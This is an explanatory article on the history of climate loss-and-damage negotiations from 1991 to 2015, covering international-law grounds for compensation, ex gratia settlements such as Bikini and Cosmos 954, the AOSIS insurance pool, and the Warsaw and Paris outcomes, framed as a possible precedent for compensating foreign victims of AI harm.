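# Climate loss and damage as a precedent for compensating foreign victims of risky industries

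## What loss and damage is and the grounds on which a country might pay

Loss and damage is the term climate negotiators use for harm from climate change that countries did not or could not prevent by cutting emissions or adapting. Vulnerable developing countries suffer a disproportionate share of this harm and did little to cause it. Since 1991 they have asked the countries that emitted most to pay. They have obtained a specialised UN body, an article in a treaty and, since 2022, a fund, but the big emitters have not accepted that they owe the money. This history is relevant to other industries that can injure people in foreign countries on a large scale, and artificial intelligence may become one of them.

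### Cutting emissions, adapting, and the harm that remains

Climate policy has three branches. Mitigation means reducing greenhouse gas emissions or enlarging the forests and other sinks that absorb them, so a country that replaces a coal plant with wind turbines is mitigating. Adaptation means adjusting to the warming that still occurs, for instance by planting mangroves to slow coastal erosion. Loss and damage covers the harm that mitigation and adaptation do not prevent.

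Some of that harm is sudden. Floods in Pakistan did about $30 billion of damage, which *An interdisciplinary approach to the Loss and Damage fund*, by Yaguma, Chin-Yee and colleagues, describes as more than a national government can fund. Some of it is slow. In the Marshall Islands, the rising sea is making the soil salty and spoiling the coconuts that islanders eat and export, according to the Lowy Institute's *A climate loss and damage fund that works*. Some of it has no market price, such as the disappearance of glaciers in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo that local people regard as deities.

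Loss and damage is hard to separate clearly from adaptation. Yaguma and colleagues borrow a scheme that distinguishes "unavoidable" losses, which no existing measure could have stopped, from "un-avoided" ones, which somebody could have stopped with more money or capacity. A village that floods because its government could not afford a sea wall has suffered an un-avoided loss, which one could equally call a failure of adaptation. Partly for such reasons, governments have never agreed on an official definition, though a definition helps to decide who can draw on a fund and for what. The term first entered an official document of the climate talks in 2007, according to *Three quick questions about Loss and Damage*, an explainer from the Danish research institute DIIS. The glossary of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC's *AR6 SYR Annex I*, uses "Loss and Damage" for the political debate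 and "losses and damages" for the harm itself.

### The talks and who takes part

The debate takes place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty whose members meet every year in a conference of the parties, or COP. Nearly 200 nations were at the latest one, which opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026 (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). At COP21, in 2015, governments adopted another treaty, the Paris Agreement, whose Article 8 deals with loss and damage.

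Countries mostly bargain in blocs. The UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* lists sixteen. The largest, the Group of 77 and China, has 135 members and contains several smaller groups with their own interests, including the Least Developed Countries and most of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a coalition of 39 island and low-lying coastal states founded in 1990. The European Union and the Umbrella Group, which includes the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and, since 2023, the United Kingdom, are on the other side of most arguments about money. Developing countries seldom stay united in these talks, but they did on loss and damage, which Jennifer Allan of the International Institute for Sustainable Development called "rare" in a report carried by VOA.

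The blocs do not divide neatly into polluters and victims. China is the largest emitter today and the second largest cumulatively since 1850, yet as a developing country it may draw on the fund. The United States, the largest emitter in history, sent no official delegation to Antalya. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the UNFCCC is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

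### Four grounds for payment

Suppose a privately owned factory's dam bursts a few kilometres upstream of a border and floods a town in the neighbouring country, causing $100 million of damage. The town might receive money from across the border for any of four reasons, and its chances depend heavily on which one its government can invoke.

One ground for payment is the breach of an international obligation. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the general rules. It reprints a text by the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law. The downstream country must show that the conduct counts as the upstream state's own and that it broke an obligation. If it succeeds, the upstream state owes full reparation for the injury. That state must restore what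 was there before, compensate for what it cannot restore, and give satisfaction, such as an apology, for whatever money does not repair.

The factory case is difficult because a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's, unless, for example, the state directed or controlled the company or later adopted the conduct as its own. The downstream government will therefore base its claim on what the upstream state itself did or neglected, such as licensing the dam without assessing the risk, failing to warn its neighbour, or failing to send inspectors. The standard is due diligence, which is a duty of conduct. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, explains that a state which took the measures required of it bears no responsibility even if the harm happens anyway. If the upstream state took those measures, it owes nothing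 on this ground for the flooded town.

Carelessness alone is also not enough to make a state liable to pay. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a claimant must prove that a state's lapse caused the damage. Without proven damage, the state may owe no money. In 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its treaty with Argentina by authorising pulp mills on a shared river without first informing Argentina, but ruled that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy.

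A state that pays compensation because it is legally responsible for the harm concedes that it broke the law. If the wrongful act is continuing, the state must also stop it and, if circumstances require, promise not to repeat it. A government whose economy depends on the activity may find these obligations more alarming than the compensation.

**Strict liability for a lawful but hazardous activity.** This ground does not require anyone to have done wrong. The International Law Commission said in an earlier draft that a state may permit a risky activity, but the victim across the border should not bear the entire loss. Under the Commission's later scheme, in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), each state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require insurance or another financial guarantee. In appropriate cases,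 an industry-wide fund backs the operator. If these sources are not enough, the state where the activity takes place should ensure that more money is available.

This is by far the best ground for the flooded town. The town must prove significant damage and show that the water came from the factory's dam, but the quality of the inspections doesn't matter. If the damage is $100 million, the factory's insurance covers $60 million and an industry fund adds $25 million, the upstream state should find a way to cover the remaining $15 million. Foreign victims should also have remedies in the upstream country that are at least as prompt and adequate as those available to its own residents. An operator that pays concedes that its activity caused the harm, but the activity remains lawful.

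The scheme's weakness is that it is not binding, as the International Law Commission says in its commentary on the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006). The Commission adds that governments accept liability for the state itself, rather than the operator, essentially only for activities in outer space. So unless a treaty or the upstream country's own law imposes strict liability, the town has no legal claim to compensation, even though it has a good argument for it.

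The principles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, and they assume that someone can trace the harm to its source. If thousands of factories in dozens of countries, rather than the one dam, had each added a little to the river over a century, the scheme would have no obvious operator to charge. For this reason, Pemmaraju, who steered the 2006 text through the Commission, wrote that climate change requires "treatment on a different basis".

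Out of **solidarity**, the upstream government may send $5 million and some tents because its neighbours are in trouble. A country on another continent with no connection to the factory may do the same. The town has to show need, but it doesn't have to prove cause or fault. The donor chooses the amount and admits no responsibility, so the town cannot sue if the money is late or too little.

Humanitarian aid works this way, and its record on climate harm is uneven. Yaguma and colleagues report criticism that it is discretionary and often starts only when a disaster reaches a certain size, which is little help to people whose fields grow saltier over twenty years. The climate fund has the same formal basis. It depends on voluntary contributions, and under the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation.

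**Having profited from the activity.** Finally, the downstream country might argue that whoever gained from the factory should help pay for the damage. That could include shareholders, customers who bought its goods cheaply, and the upstream treasury that taxed it, even though none of them ran the dam. The claimant would have to identify the gains and connect them to the activity that did the harm. A payer would be conceding that it had benefited, but not that it was guilty. If the factory earned its owners $30 million over its whole life, however, it is not clear that this ground supports a claim for the other $70 million of damage.

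International law offers little support for making a country pay because it benefited from the activity that caused the harm. The closest support is a remark in the International Law Commission's 2006 commentary that whoever controls or supervises a hazardous activity may be liable "as the beneficiary of the activity". Benefit there helps to justify charging someone who already has control, so the remark does not cover a country that merely grew rich while others ran the factories. In the climate debate, the argument is therefore mainly moral, and its strength depends on how much of rich countries' present wealth one attributes to past emissions.

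### Paying without admitting

Each of these grounds describes what a country would concede if it paid for that reason and said so, but governments settling a dispute need not be candid about their reasons. They can pay a country that believes it has a legal claim and state in the settlement that the payment implies nothing about the law. In such a benefit-without-liability bargain, the victims receive money or institutions, and the payers admit no legal duty to compensate. The bargain is worded as solidarity, but it differs from ordinary aid because the payer has some connection to the harm and the recipient has been asking for more than charity.

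Governments were offering compensation without admitting liability before the climate talks began. On 1 March 1954, an American nuclear test at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. In *Special Compensatory Relief and Rehabilitation Assistance for Japan*, Stassen (1954) reminded President Eisenhower that the United States had offered compensation "without admission of any liability". The American embassy first suggested $150,000. Japan put its losses at slightly over $7 million, of which about $800,000 was direct damage, according to a memorandum in the US State Department's published records.

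The two sides negotiated the wording separately from the amount. In December the US Embassy in Tokyo (1954) handed over draft notes with the amount left blank, hoping to settle the text first. A Japanese official replied that his ministry considered the United States legally liable but did not wish to press the issue, and he suggested deleting the phrase that set the question of liability aside. The embassy's officer called that phrase essential. Japan then gave way, and according to a later cable from the US Embassy in Tokyo (1954), it asked for little more than replacing "act of grace" with "ex gratia", because of how the English phrase translated into Japanese. The US State Department's records show that the governments exchanged notes on 4 January 1955, for $2 million. By then the United States had raised its offer thirteenfold without changing its position on liability.

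The case of a Soviet satellite suggests that payers avoid admitting liability even where the law is not in doubt. Cosmos 954, which carried radioactive material, broke up over Canada in January 1978. Canada claimed slightly over C$6 million, relying on the convention that establishes strict liability for states in outer space, the only field where they have accepted it for themselves. The two governments settled in 1981 for C$3 million, "in full and final settlement" under the protocol reproduced in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities* (1981). *After the Fall*, a legal analysis of the Canadian claims, notes that the settlement "did not expressly acknowledge legal liability".

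The protocol also closed the matter, which is easy to confuse with refusing to admit liability. Under the 2001 articles, an injured state loses its claim if it validly waives it or if its conduct amounts to accepting that the claim has lapsed. If a payer denies liability without obtaining such a release, the victim may take the money and still go to court. States can also agree on special rules that displace the general law of responsibility between them (*lex specialis*). So when a climate text excludes liability, the vulnerable countries may have given up a claim or only failed to have it recognised.

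### Two senses of precedent

Lawyers and negotiators use the word "precedent" differently. In English law, a higher court's ruling binds lower courts in later cases. International law has very little binding precedent of this kind. A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the states in that case, and a treaty binds only the states that joined it, on the subject it covers.

Negotiators usually use "precedent" in a looser sense, to mean an arrangement that people copy because it saves them work or gives them an argument. Franczak (2022) made a case of this kind in *Options for a Loss and Damage Financial Mechanism*, just before governments agreed on the climate fund. He noted that governments had created an Adaptation Fund in 2001 but taken until 2008 to complete its legal framework. Although nothing obliged them to follow that model, he argued that having it might help developing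 countries obtain a loss and damage fund more quickly.

The formulas of 1955, 1981 and 2015 are similar, but that does not show that one served as a model for another. Payers who fear open-ended claims may simply arrive at similar wording each time. The difference matters for prediction, because copying depends on whether the next negotiators know the earlier deal and find it useful, while a pattern that comes from the payers' incentives should recur wherever those incentives do.

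The question about AI concerns precedent in the looser sense. No climate text obliges a state to compensate people harmed abroad by an AI system, or excuses it from doing so. The climate case can help in judging whether governments negotiating over such harm would seek the same bargain, and whether the victims would have enough leverage to get a better one.

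## The island states' insurance proposal and the first refusals, 1991 to 2012

Negotiations on the UNFCCC began in February 1991, when AOSIS was newly formed. Its members emitted very little and had little influence in world politics, but they had capable lawyers. Toussaint (2023), in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law*, credits their main proposal largely to Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer who worked for an organisation that advised AOSIS free of charge. Toussaint drew on archives and interviews with six participants in the talks.

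AOSIS sought compensation in two ways. In June 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of the alliance, proposed that the treaty leave the existing rules on liability for damage intact and recognise that polluters must repair the damage they cause. In December it proposed a scheme that would pay island states without requiring them to invoke those rules.

### How the pool would have worked

AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) sets out an International Insurance Pool under the direction of the COP. Industrialised countries would have to pay into it, and the most vulnerable small island and low-lying developing countries would draw on it for loss and damage from sea-level rise. Because the insured countries would pay no premium, Linnerooth-Bayer classes the pool as a compensation mechanism rather than insurance in the technical sense. In the 2007 presentation *Insurance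 mechanisms for SIDS to address the impacts of climate change*, Mace calls it a "collective loss sharing scheme".

Industrialised countries would have paid nothing for the first ten years after the treaty came into force. AOSIS explained that scientists expected to need about that long to establish how far temperatures and sea levels would rise. If the sea was rising at an agreed rate after those ten years, industrialised countries would together contribute an agreed percentage of their combined gross national product. If it was not, the pool's governing authority would check the rate again every five years. The UNFCCC came into force in March 1994, so the first contributions could have fallen due in 2004.

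Before anyone could claim, both the rate and the total amount of global sea-level rise also had to reach agreed figures, the sea in the insured area had to stand an agreed height above a baseline, and a year then had to pass. AOSIS left all these figures blank for governments to negotiate. It thought decades might pass before any claim was possible, and calculated that each billion dollars invested at a real return of 5% would grow to $4.3 billion in thirty years.

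Governments would register in advance what they wanted to insure, and the authority would agree a value with each of them. The value of things that people buy and sell would be based on the area's gross domestic product. On that basis alone, an atoll whose inhabitants live mainly by fishing for themselves would be worth almost nothing. AOSIS therefore asked for "total economic values", which also include the value people place on being able to use something later and on its existence. In its notes, AOSIS mentioned the loss of a homeland and the possible loss of the 200-mile fishing and mining zone around an island that disappears. The proposal also left the formulae for valuing such things to later negotiation.

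The pool would pay if villagers abandoned their flooded land, and usually also if they put their houses on stilts because the water was about to reach them. A sea wall built well in advance would instead be paid for from a separate climate fund, which AOSIS proposed alongside the pool. The authority would consider whether a claimant could reasonably have avoided the loss, including whether it could have afforded to. A government too poor to build a sea wall would therefore not automatically lose its claim for not having one. If valid claims exceeded the money in the pool, claimants would share what there was.

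### The formula and its nuclear model

In paragraph 4 of its proposal, AOSIS describes its formula for dividing the bill as "modelled on the 1963 Brussels Supplementary Convention", under which a group of European countries share the cost of compensating victims of a nuclear accident. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention of 29th July 1960* (1963) confirms this.

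| | Brussels convention, Article 12 | AOSIS proposal, paragraph 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of a country's share | Its part of all members' GNP in the year before the accident | Its part of all industrialised countries' GNP in the year before the contribution |
| The other half | Its part of the thermal power of all members' reactors at the date of the accident | Its part of all industrialised countries' CO2 emissions in the year before the contribution |
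| Sum to divide | Compensation above a fixed threshold, up to a ceiling | At first, an agreed percentage of combined GNP; later, enough to meet expected claims |
| Who can benefit | Mainly victims in the member countries | Small island and low-lying developing countries |

In both cases, then, a country pays partly according to its wealth and partly according to how much of the hazardous activity it hosts. Written out for the AOSIS version:

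share of country *i* = ½ × (GNP of *i* ÷ total GNP) + ½ × (CO2 of *i* ÷ total CO2)

Suppose there are only three industrialised countries, with a combined GNP of $10 trillion, and they have agreed to contribute 0.01% of it, or $1 billion. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Country | Part of GNP | Part of CO2 | Share of the bill | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 60% | 55% | $550 million |
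| B | 30% | 14% | 22% | $220 million |
| C | 20% | 26% | 23% | $230 million |

B's economy is half as large again as C's, but B pays slightly less because C emits nearly twice as much.

AOSIS argued that the formula would encourage countries to cut their emissions, but it would lower a country's contribution only if that country cut faster than the others. If A halves its emissions while B and C don't change theirs, A's contribution falls to about $464 million, B's rises to $250 million and C's to about $286 million. If all three halve their emissions, no country's contribution changes. They would gain only later, if a slower rise in sea level postponed or reduced the claims.

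The formula also counts only a single year's emissions, so a country that had burned coal since 1850 would pay the same as one that had industrialised in the 1970s if their economies and current emissions were the same. Toussaint thinks it more likely that AOSIS was following the international oil-spill fund, which charged contributors according to the previous year's oil deliveries, than that it made a tactical choice to avoid an argument about the past. The Brussels formula would explain it equally well, since it too counts only recent GNP and the reactors existing at the time.

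AOSIS copied only the top layer of the nuclear scheme. Under the Brussels convention as amended in 1982, the reactor operator's insurance pays first, up to at least 5 million Special Drawing Rights (a unit of account of the International Monetary Fund). The country where the reactor stands then pays up to 175 million, and the formula applies only to the shared layer between 175 and 300 million. The AOSIS pool had no liable operator to pay first. Toussaint reports that Wilford ruled out ordinary legal tests of liability because it was too hard to show whose emissions had caused which loss.

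Another difference probably mattered more to the countries that AOSIS wanted to charge. Each member of the Brussels convention might one day be the victim of a neighbour's accident, so each gets some protection in return for its promise to pay. The industrialised countries would have got nothing back from the AOSIS pool.

### Why the industrialised countries refused

The proposal entered the draft treaty as an annex. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991), dated 19 December, has the whole annex in square brackets to show that governments had not agreed on it. The annex stayed in the draft until the last negotiating session, in May 1992.

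In the United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, Wilford writes that negotiators removed all the substantive annexes because too little time remained before the Rio summit and because some countries thought the treaty should not deal with detailed mechanisms. That may well be accurate, but Wilford still hoped to bring the scheme back in a later protocol, so he had reason to present its removal as procedural.

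Compensation also disappeared from the main text, though not for lack of time. Early in 1992, the draft still contained a bracketed paragraph under which countries responsible for climate damage would compensate those who suffered it. According to Toussaint, industrialised countries opposed any notion of responsibility, liability or compensation throughout the talks. Developing countries badly wanted the United States, then the largest emitter, to join the treaty. At a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, members of the Group of 77 led by India, China and Brazil agreed to soften their position on guilt and historical responsibility, and the final treaty omitted the paragraph. The United States kept resisting any implication of historical responsibility until the last days of the negotiations. The treaty calls on developed countries to take the lead but does not give their large share of emissions as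 the reason.

Toussaint documents the refusal more fully than the reasons for it. One participant recalled "a strong determination to avoid anything to do with liability". The proposed pool would not have established liability, but it would have created a compulsory debt, of unknown size, that grew with a country's share of emissions. A finance ministry could reasonably regard that as equivalent to liability. James Cameron, a lawyer who helped to develop the proposal, gives a more general explanation in *L&D Pilot Funding Arrangements* (Müller and Bakhtaoui, 2023): a scheme of mandatory payments needs effective binding guarantees, which international cooperation usually lacks.

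The treaty kept one trace of the scheme. In Article 4.8, the parties promise to give "full consideration" to the actions necessary to meet the needs of developing countries, "including actions related to funding, insurance and the transfer of technology". Small island countries come first in the list that follows. A government can comply by considering insurance and deciding against it. Article 4.4 goes further and obliges developed countries to help particularly vulnerable ones with the costs of adaptation. Wilford's chapter claims that the AOSIS scheme was directed at precisely these costs, although it had left most protective measures to the separate climate fund. Wilford had drafted the scheme and, having failed to obtain compensation, was already describing the pool as help with adaptation.

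### The declarations

Like the pool, the clause preserving existing rules on liability was left out of the treaty that governments signed, though it was still in a consolidated draft of August 1991. Several island states therefore stated the point in declarations of their own. When Nauru signed in June 1992, it declared that its signature would "in no way constitute a renunciation of any rights" it had under the law of state responsibility over the effects of climate change. The UNFCCC's *Declarations Status of Ratification of the Convention* lists nearly identical statements by Fiji and Kiribati and a similar one by Papua New Guinea. In a letter to the International Court of Justice, Nauru (2024) said that Tuvalu made one too, though the UNFCCC's list mistakenly prints a statement by the Solomon Islands under Tuvalu's name. Nine states, including the Philippines, later made such declarations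 when they joined the Paris Agreement.

Nauru concedes that a state cannot change a treaty for other parties by attaching a declaration to its own signature. It argues instead from customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as binding. A new customary rule needs the support of the states it particularly affects. Nauru, which was arguing its own case, reasons that the climate treaties therefore could not have displaced the general law of responsibility while the states most exposed to the harm were openly saying that the treaties did not do so and no other party objected. The Court considered the declarations in its 2025 opinion. From the start, the declarations meant that the island states, unlike Canada in the satellite settlement, joined the climate treaty without giving up any further claims.

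### From "compensate" to "address"

For the next fifteen years the insurance idea made little progress. AOSIS observed, some time after the COP of 2001, that governments had not set up any insurance mechanism under the UNFCCC or its Kyoto Protocol. Part of the difficulty was that the word "insurance" was used for two different things. In her 2007 presentation Mace explained that "there is insurance and there is insurance", meaning ordinary policies against storms and floods, and a fund for land lost to the sea. Private insurers sell the ordinary policies, but they can't profitably insure an island against a sea that is certain to rise, because their business depends on not knowing which customers will suffer a loss.

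The 1991 proposal had used the phrase "loss and damage" for what its pool would compensate vulnerable countries for. The Bali Action Plan, a programme for negotiating a new climate agreement adopted in December 2007, called only for consideration of "means to address" loss and damage. According to *Loss and Damage from Climate Change*, a scholarly volume, developed countries conceded stronger language on adaptation in exchange for more action by developing countries on emissions. The item on loss and damage combined disaster reduction, climate impacts and particularly vulnerable countries in one long phrase, and the book attributes its length to the difficulty of getting the item included. It was unclear whether the item covered slow changes as well as disasters.

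AOSIS at once used the new wording to propose a more detailed version of its insurance mechanism, which divided the old pool into three parts (AOSIS 2008). AOSIS (2012) restated these as insurance against extreme weather, risk management, and a "Rehabilitation/Compensatory Component" for slow changes such as sea-level rise.

At Cancun in 2010, governments took up some of this list. Their decision, UNFCCC (2010), set up a work programme on loss and damage and invited views on a possible insurance facility for severe weather and on "rehabilitation measures" for slow-onset events. It did not mention compensation. It settled the doubt left by Bali by expressly covering slow changes, from rising seas and melting glaciers to desertification. But it placed all this under adaptation and provided for workshops, expert meetings and a report. In the same decision, governments asked developed countries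 for new and additional money for adaptation and listed by number the paragraphs whose activities the money should support, but the list leaves out the paragraphs on loss and damage.

The change of wording had advantages for both sides. The 1991 scheme would have helped a few dozen small or low-lying countries with one kind of harm. "Loss and damage" could also include drought in the Sahel and floods in South Asia, which gave most of the Group of 77 a reason to support it. AOSIS could still use the term to mean compensation, and plainly did. Developed countries could discuss loss and damage without implying that they had caused the harm or owed anything for it. As long as nobody defined the term, the United States in particular could maintain that loss and damage was part of adaptation and should be paid for out of adaptation money. Vulnerable countries gave up the most concrete features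 of their original proposal, the compulsory contributions and the formula, in return for a permanent place on the agenda.

By the Doha conference of 2012, developing countries also wanted an institution. The previous year's decision, at Durban, had referred to exploring possible mechanisms, "including an international mechanism". According to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that relied on unnamed sources, developing countries regarded those last two words as fundamental, while the United States opposed any mention of a mechanism. As part of the final package, the conference's Qatari president, Abdullah Hamad Al-Attiyah, proposed a compromise under which governments would establish "institutional arrangements, such as an international mechanism" at their next session, in Warsaw in November 2013. The words "such as" left open whether those arrangements would include a mechanism.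 The title of his draft, the UNFCCC's *Approaches to address loss and damage associated with climate change impacts* (2012), ends with the words "to enhance adaptive capacity", so loss and damage still formally belonged to adaptation.

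## The Warsaw mechanism and the Paris clause excluding liability, 2013 to 2015

Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines on 8 November 2013, three days before the next COP opened in Warsaw. In an emotional speech, the Philippines' lead negotiator, Naderev Saño, called loss and damage a "reality today across the world", as Gabbatiss recounts in *Timeline* (2022), a history of the issue for the news site Carbon Brief.

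Despite the promise made at Doha, developed countries wanted to postpone the matter until after 2015, when they expected to have a new climate treaty. They would not change their position, and the negotiators of the Group of 77 and China (G77) walked out, according to *UN climate talks G77 and China stage walkout over loss and damage*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The next day hundreds of campaigners left too. One of the two ambassadors running the talks was Robert Van Lierop of St Kitts and Nevis, who in 1991 had submitted the island states' insurance proposal on behalf of Vanuatu.

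### The word "under"

By Saturday 23 November, a day after the conference should have ended, delegates were arguing about the word "under". The final draft established an international mechanism for loss and damage "under the Cancun Adaptation Framework", the programme of adaptation work that governments had agreed in 2010. The G77 wanted loss and damage to be a third branch of the climate regime, beside mitigation and adaptation. The United States refused to separate it from adaptation. Zhu, in *COP 19 establishes Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage*, a report for the Third World Network, attributes this refusal to concern about the financial and legal implications of a third branch. This is plausible, because a donor can help a country prepare for future warming without conceding anything about the past, whereas a separate branch would deal with damage already done and soon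 raise the question of who had caused it.

Fiji, speaking for the G77, told the closing session that it accepted every word of the draft except "under". Nauru, speaking for AOSIS, replied to the Americans that this was a red line for the islands too. Canada asked for a fifteen-minute break, but a group of delegates, including the chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, and Sai Navoti of Fiji, huddled for an hour before finding a compromise.

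The word "under" stayed, but governments agreed to review the mechanism in 2016, including its "structure, mandate and effectiveness". They also acknowledged in the preamble that loss and damage "in some cases involves more than" adaptation can reduce. That sentence was not in the COP president's draft, UNFCCC's *Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage associated with climate change impacts* (2013). The Philippines recorded its view that the review could also move the mechanism out from under adaptation. In effect, the developing countries had accepted the word in exchange for the chance to contest it again in 2016.

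### What the mechanism could do

Governments gave the Warsaw mechanism three functions.

| Function | Means listed in the decision |
| --- | --- |
| Improving knowledge of how to manage the risks | Filling gaps in expertise, sharing data, compiling overviews of good practice |
| Strengthening coordination among the organisations involved | Leadership and, where appropriate, oversight under the UNFCCC; dialogue with bodies outside it |
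| Enhancing action and support, including finance, technology and capacity-building | Technical guidance, recommendations to the COP, help in mobilising money from others |

An executive committee would guide this work and report to the COP every year. It began with ten members, two from each of five existing UNFCCC bodies. It could recommend how to raise money but had none to distribute, so a government rebuilding after a typhoon could ask for technical guidance but not for reconstruction funds. In a separate paragraph, governments "requested" developed countries to provide finance, without naming an amount or a date. They made even the secretariat's work on the mechanism depend on whether funds were available.

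The Warsaw mechanism did not include the rehabilitation and compensation that AOSIS had sought. The Philippines complained in Warsaw that placing the mechanism under adaptation limited it to adaptation and risk management and left out the recovery of ruined livelihoods and communities. Burkett (2016), in *Reading Between the Red Lines*, a law journal article on the negotiations, adds that the mechanism was an interim measure with no long-term institutional basis. Its supporters still regarded it as a qualified victory because no UNFCCC institution had previously dealt with loss and damage. Khor (2013), in *Loss and Damage Mechanism Set Up for Climate Change*, called it simply "a victory for the developing countries".

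### The positions before Paris

The mechanism rested only on a COP decision, and vulnerable countries wanted something more durable. They demanded that the planned Paris treaty include an article on loss and damage, separate from adaptation. According to Burkett, AOSIS would not join an agreement without one. The Wilson Center's *Not Fully Lost and Damaged* reports that Pa Ousman Jarju, who chaired the Least Developed Countries, said he did not foresee an outcome in Paris without loss and damage.

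At the Lima conference in 2014, a year before Paris, governments could not agree "on how or even whether" the treaty should mention loss and damage, according to *Adapting the Paris Agreement* (2016). The draft they took to Paris contained an option from developing countries that provided for liability and compensation, and another from the Umbrella Group that deleted loss and damage altogether.

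By then the American government was separating loss and damage from liability. Secretary of State John Kerry said that the United States was not against loss and damage but wanted to frame it "in a way that doesn't create a legal remedy". He said that Congress would never accept such a remedy and that the effect would be "to kill the deal". That September, the Center for American Progress (2015), a Washington think tank, similarly warned outsiders not to confuse loss and damage with liability or compensation.

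Kerry's argument was also a good bargaining position. The political scientist Robert Putnam observed in 1988 that a negotiator who needs a hostile legislature's approval can refuse terms more credibly than one who doesn't. *Loss and Damage from Climate Change* applies this to Paris and concludes that the constraint forced AOSIS to put aside its claims about responsibility and look for a compromise. The opposition in Congress was real, but other governments benefited from it. Kaveh Guilanpour, who had negotiated for both the EU and AOSIS, told Gabbatiss that a very large number of countries "hide behind the US" while holding exactly the same position.

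The United States also needed the islands' help against the large developing countries that were resisting other parts of the treaty, and it could hardly expect that help without some concession on loss and damage. In his memoir, quoted in RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), Stern recalls advice from Pete Betts, a European counterpart, a few weeks before a preparatory meeting in Germany. Betts said the developed countries would lose if they faced the whole developing world but would win if the "vulnerables and progressives" joined them. Stern writes that he placed the United States "squarely on the side of progressives". The Marshall Islands had meanwhile brought together about fifteen ministers from different regions in a group that grew into the High-Ambition Coalition, a loose alliance of up to 100 countries.

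### From 1 to 12 December 2015

The compromise took shape early. On 1 December President Obama met the leaders of five island states in Paris and announced $30 million for insurance against climate disasters. Friedman (2015) reported the same day, in *Obama defends climate diplomacy, backs aid for islands*, that Kerry had recently telephoned Tuvalu's prime minister, Enele Sopoaga, about loss and damage. Sopoaga said the islands were "fully sensitive" to American fears of liability and had already discussed possible compromise wording among themselves.

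Negotiators made much less progress in the formal sessions. On 3 December Tuvalu complained that the group responsible for loss and damage had not discussed its substance, and asked to restore wording that kept loss and damage as a separate article, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). In the second week two ministers, from Bolivia and Sweden, took over the consultations and reported no convergence on the institutional arrangements. On 9 December the G77 again called for a separate article, while the Maldives, speaking for AOSIS, said work on the wording was continuing.

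That work included direct talks between the United States and small island states, which Kerry called a "meeting of the minds". James Fletcher, the Saint Lucian minister, told the *Financial Times* that lawyers had to calm American and European fears of creating a mechanism for liability while making sure that "we do not give up any rights that we presently already have".

One option in the draft Paris Agreement released on the evening of 10 December 2015 put the exclusion of liability in the treaty article on loss and damage, followed by a phrase protecting existing rights. The final version, released two days later, put the exclusion in a different document and omitted the phrase.

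| | Option in the draft of 10 December | Text adopted on 12 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What parties undertake | They "shall enhance action and support" | They "should enhance understanding, action and support", "as appropriate" |
| Where the exclusion appears | In the treaty article | In the accompanying COP decision |
| Wording of the exclusion | Support must not "involve or provide a basis for liability or compensation" | Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation" |
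| Existing rights | "nor prejudice existing rights under international law" | Not mentioned |

It is less certain who agreed to these last changes. Raman's *What countries agreed to under the Paris Agreement (Part 2)*, also written for the Third World Network, cites a single unnamed source who said the United States, the EU, the Maldives, Saint Lucia, Jamaica, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu made a closed-door deal. Raman reports that most developing countries seem to have learned of it too late to object. Earth Negotiations Bulletin praises the French presidency for a highly transparent process with no surprise text at the end. The two accounts can be reconciled. Every delegation could read the proposed exclusion on 10 December, so the idea surprised nobody who had followed the drafts, but a small group may well have settled its final form in private. Saint Lucia and Jamaica both specifically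 praised the separate treatment of loss and damage after the agreement was adopted, which fits Raman's list.

Raman's source also thought that the islands might have accepted the exclusion in return for a mention of 1.5°C in the treaty's temperature goal, which the United States had opposed at the start of the conference. Sopoaga had denied any such bargain in advance, saying that understandings with the Americans would "not mean a trade-off of 1.5 global goal for loss and damage", according to RNZ (2015), New Zealand's public broadcaster. One anonymous source is not enough to establish whether there was a bargain. The Americans wanted the islands as allies, so they had a reason to give ground on both issues, whether or not anyone explicitly traded one for the other.

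The conference president, Laurent Fabius, declared the agreement adopted at 7:26 p.m. on 12 December. Nicaragua's minister, Paul Oquist, complained that Fabius had not called on Nicaragua to speak before doing so. Oquist asked for the liability exclusion to be deleted and for a compensation fund based on historical responsibility. Fabius promised to note these remarks in the conference report.

### A treaty article and a conference decision

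In Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, governments "recognize the importance of averting, minimizing and addressing loss and damage", but the article does not oblige anyone to pay. It says they should work on the problem "on a cooperative and facilitative basis" and suggests eight areas, including early warning, slow-onset events, insurance and non-economic losses. It also writes the Warsaw mechanism into the treaty, puts it under the authority of the countries that join the agreement, and allows them to strengthen it.

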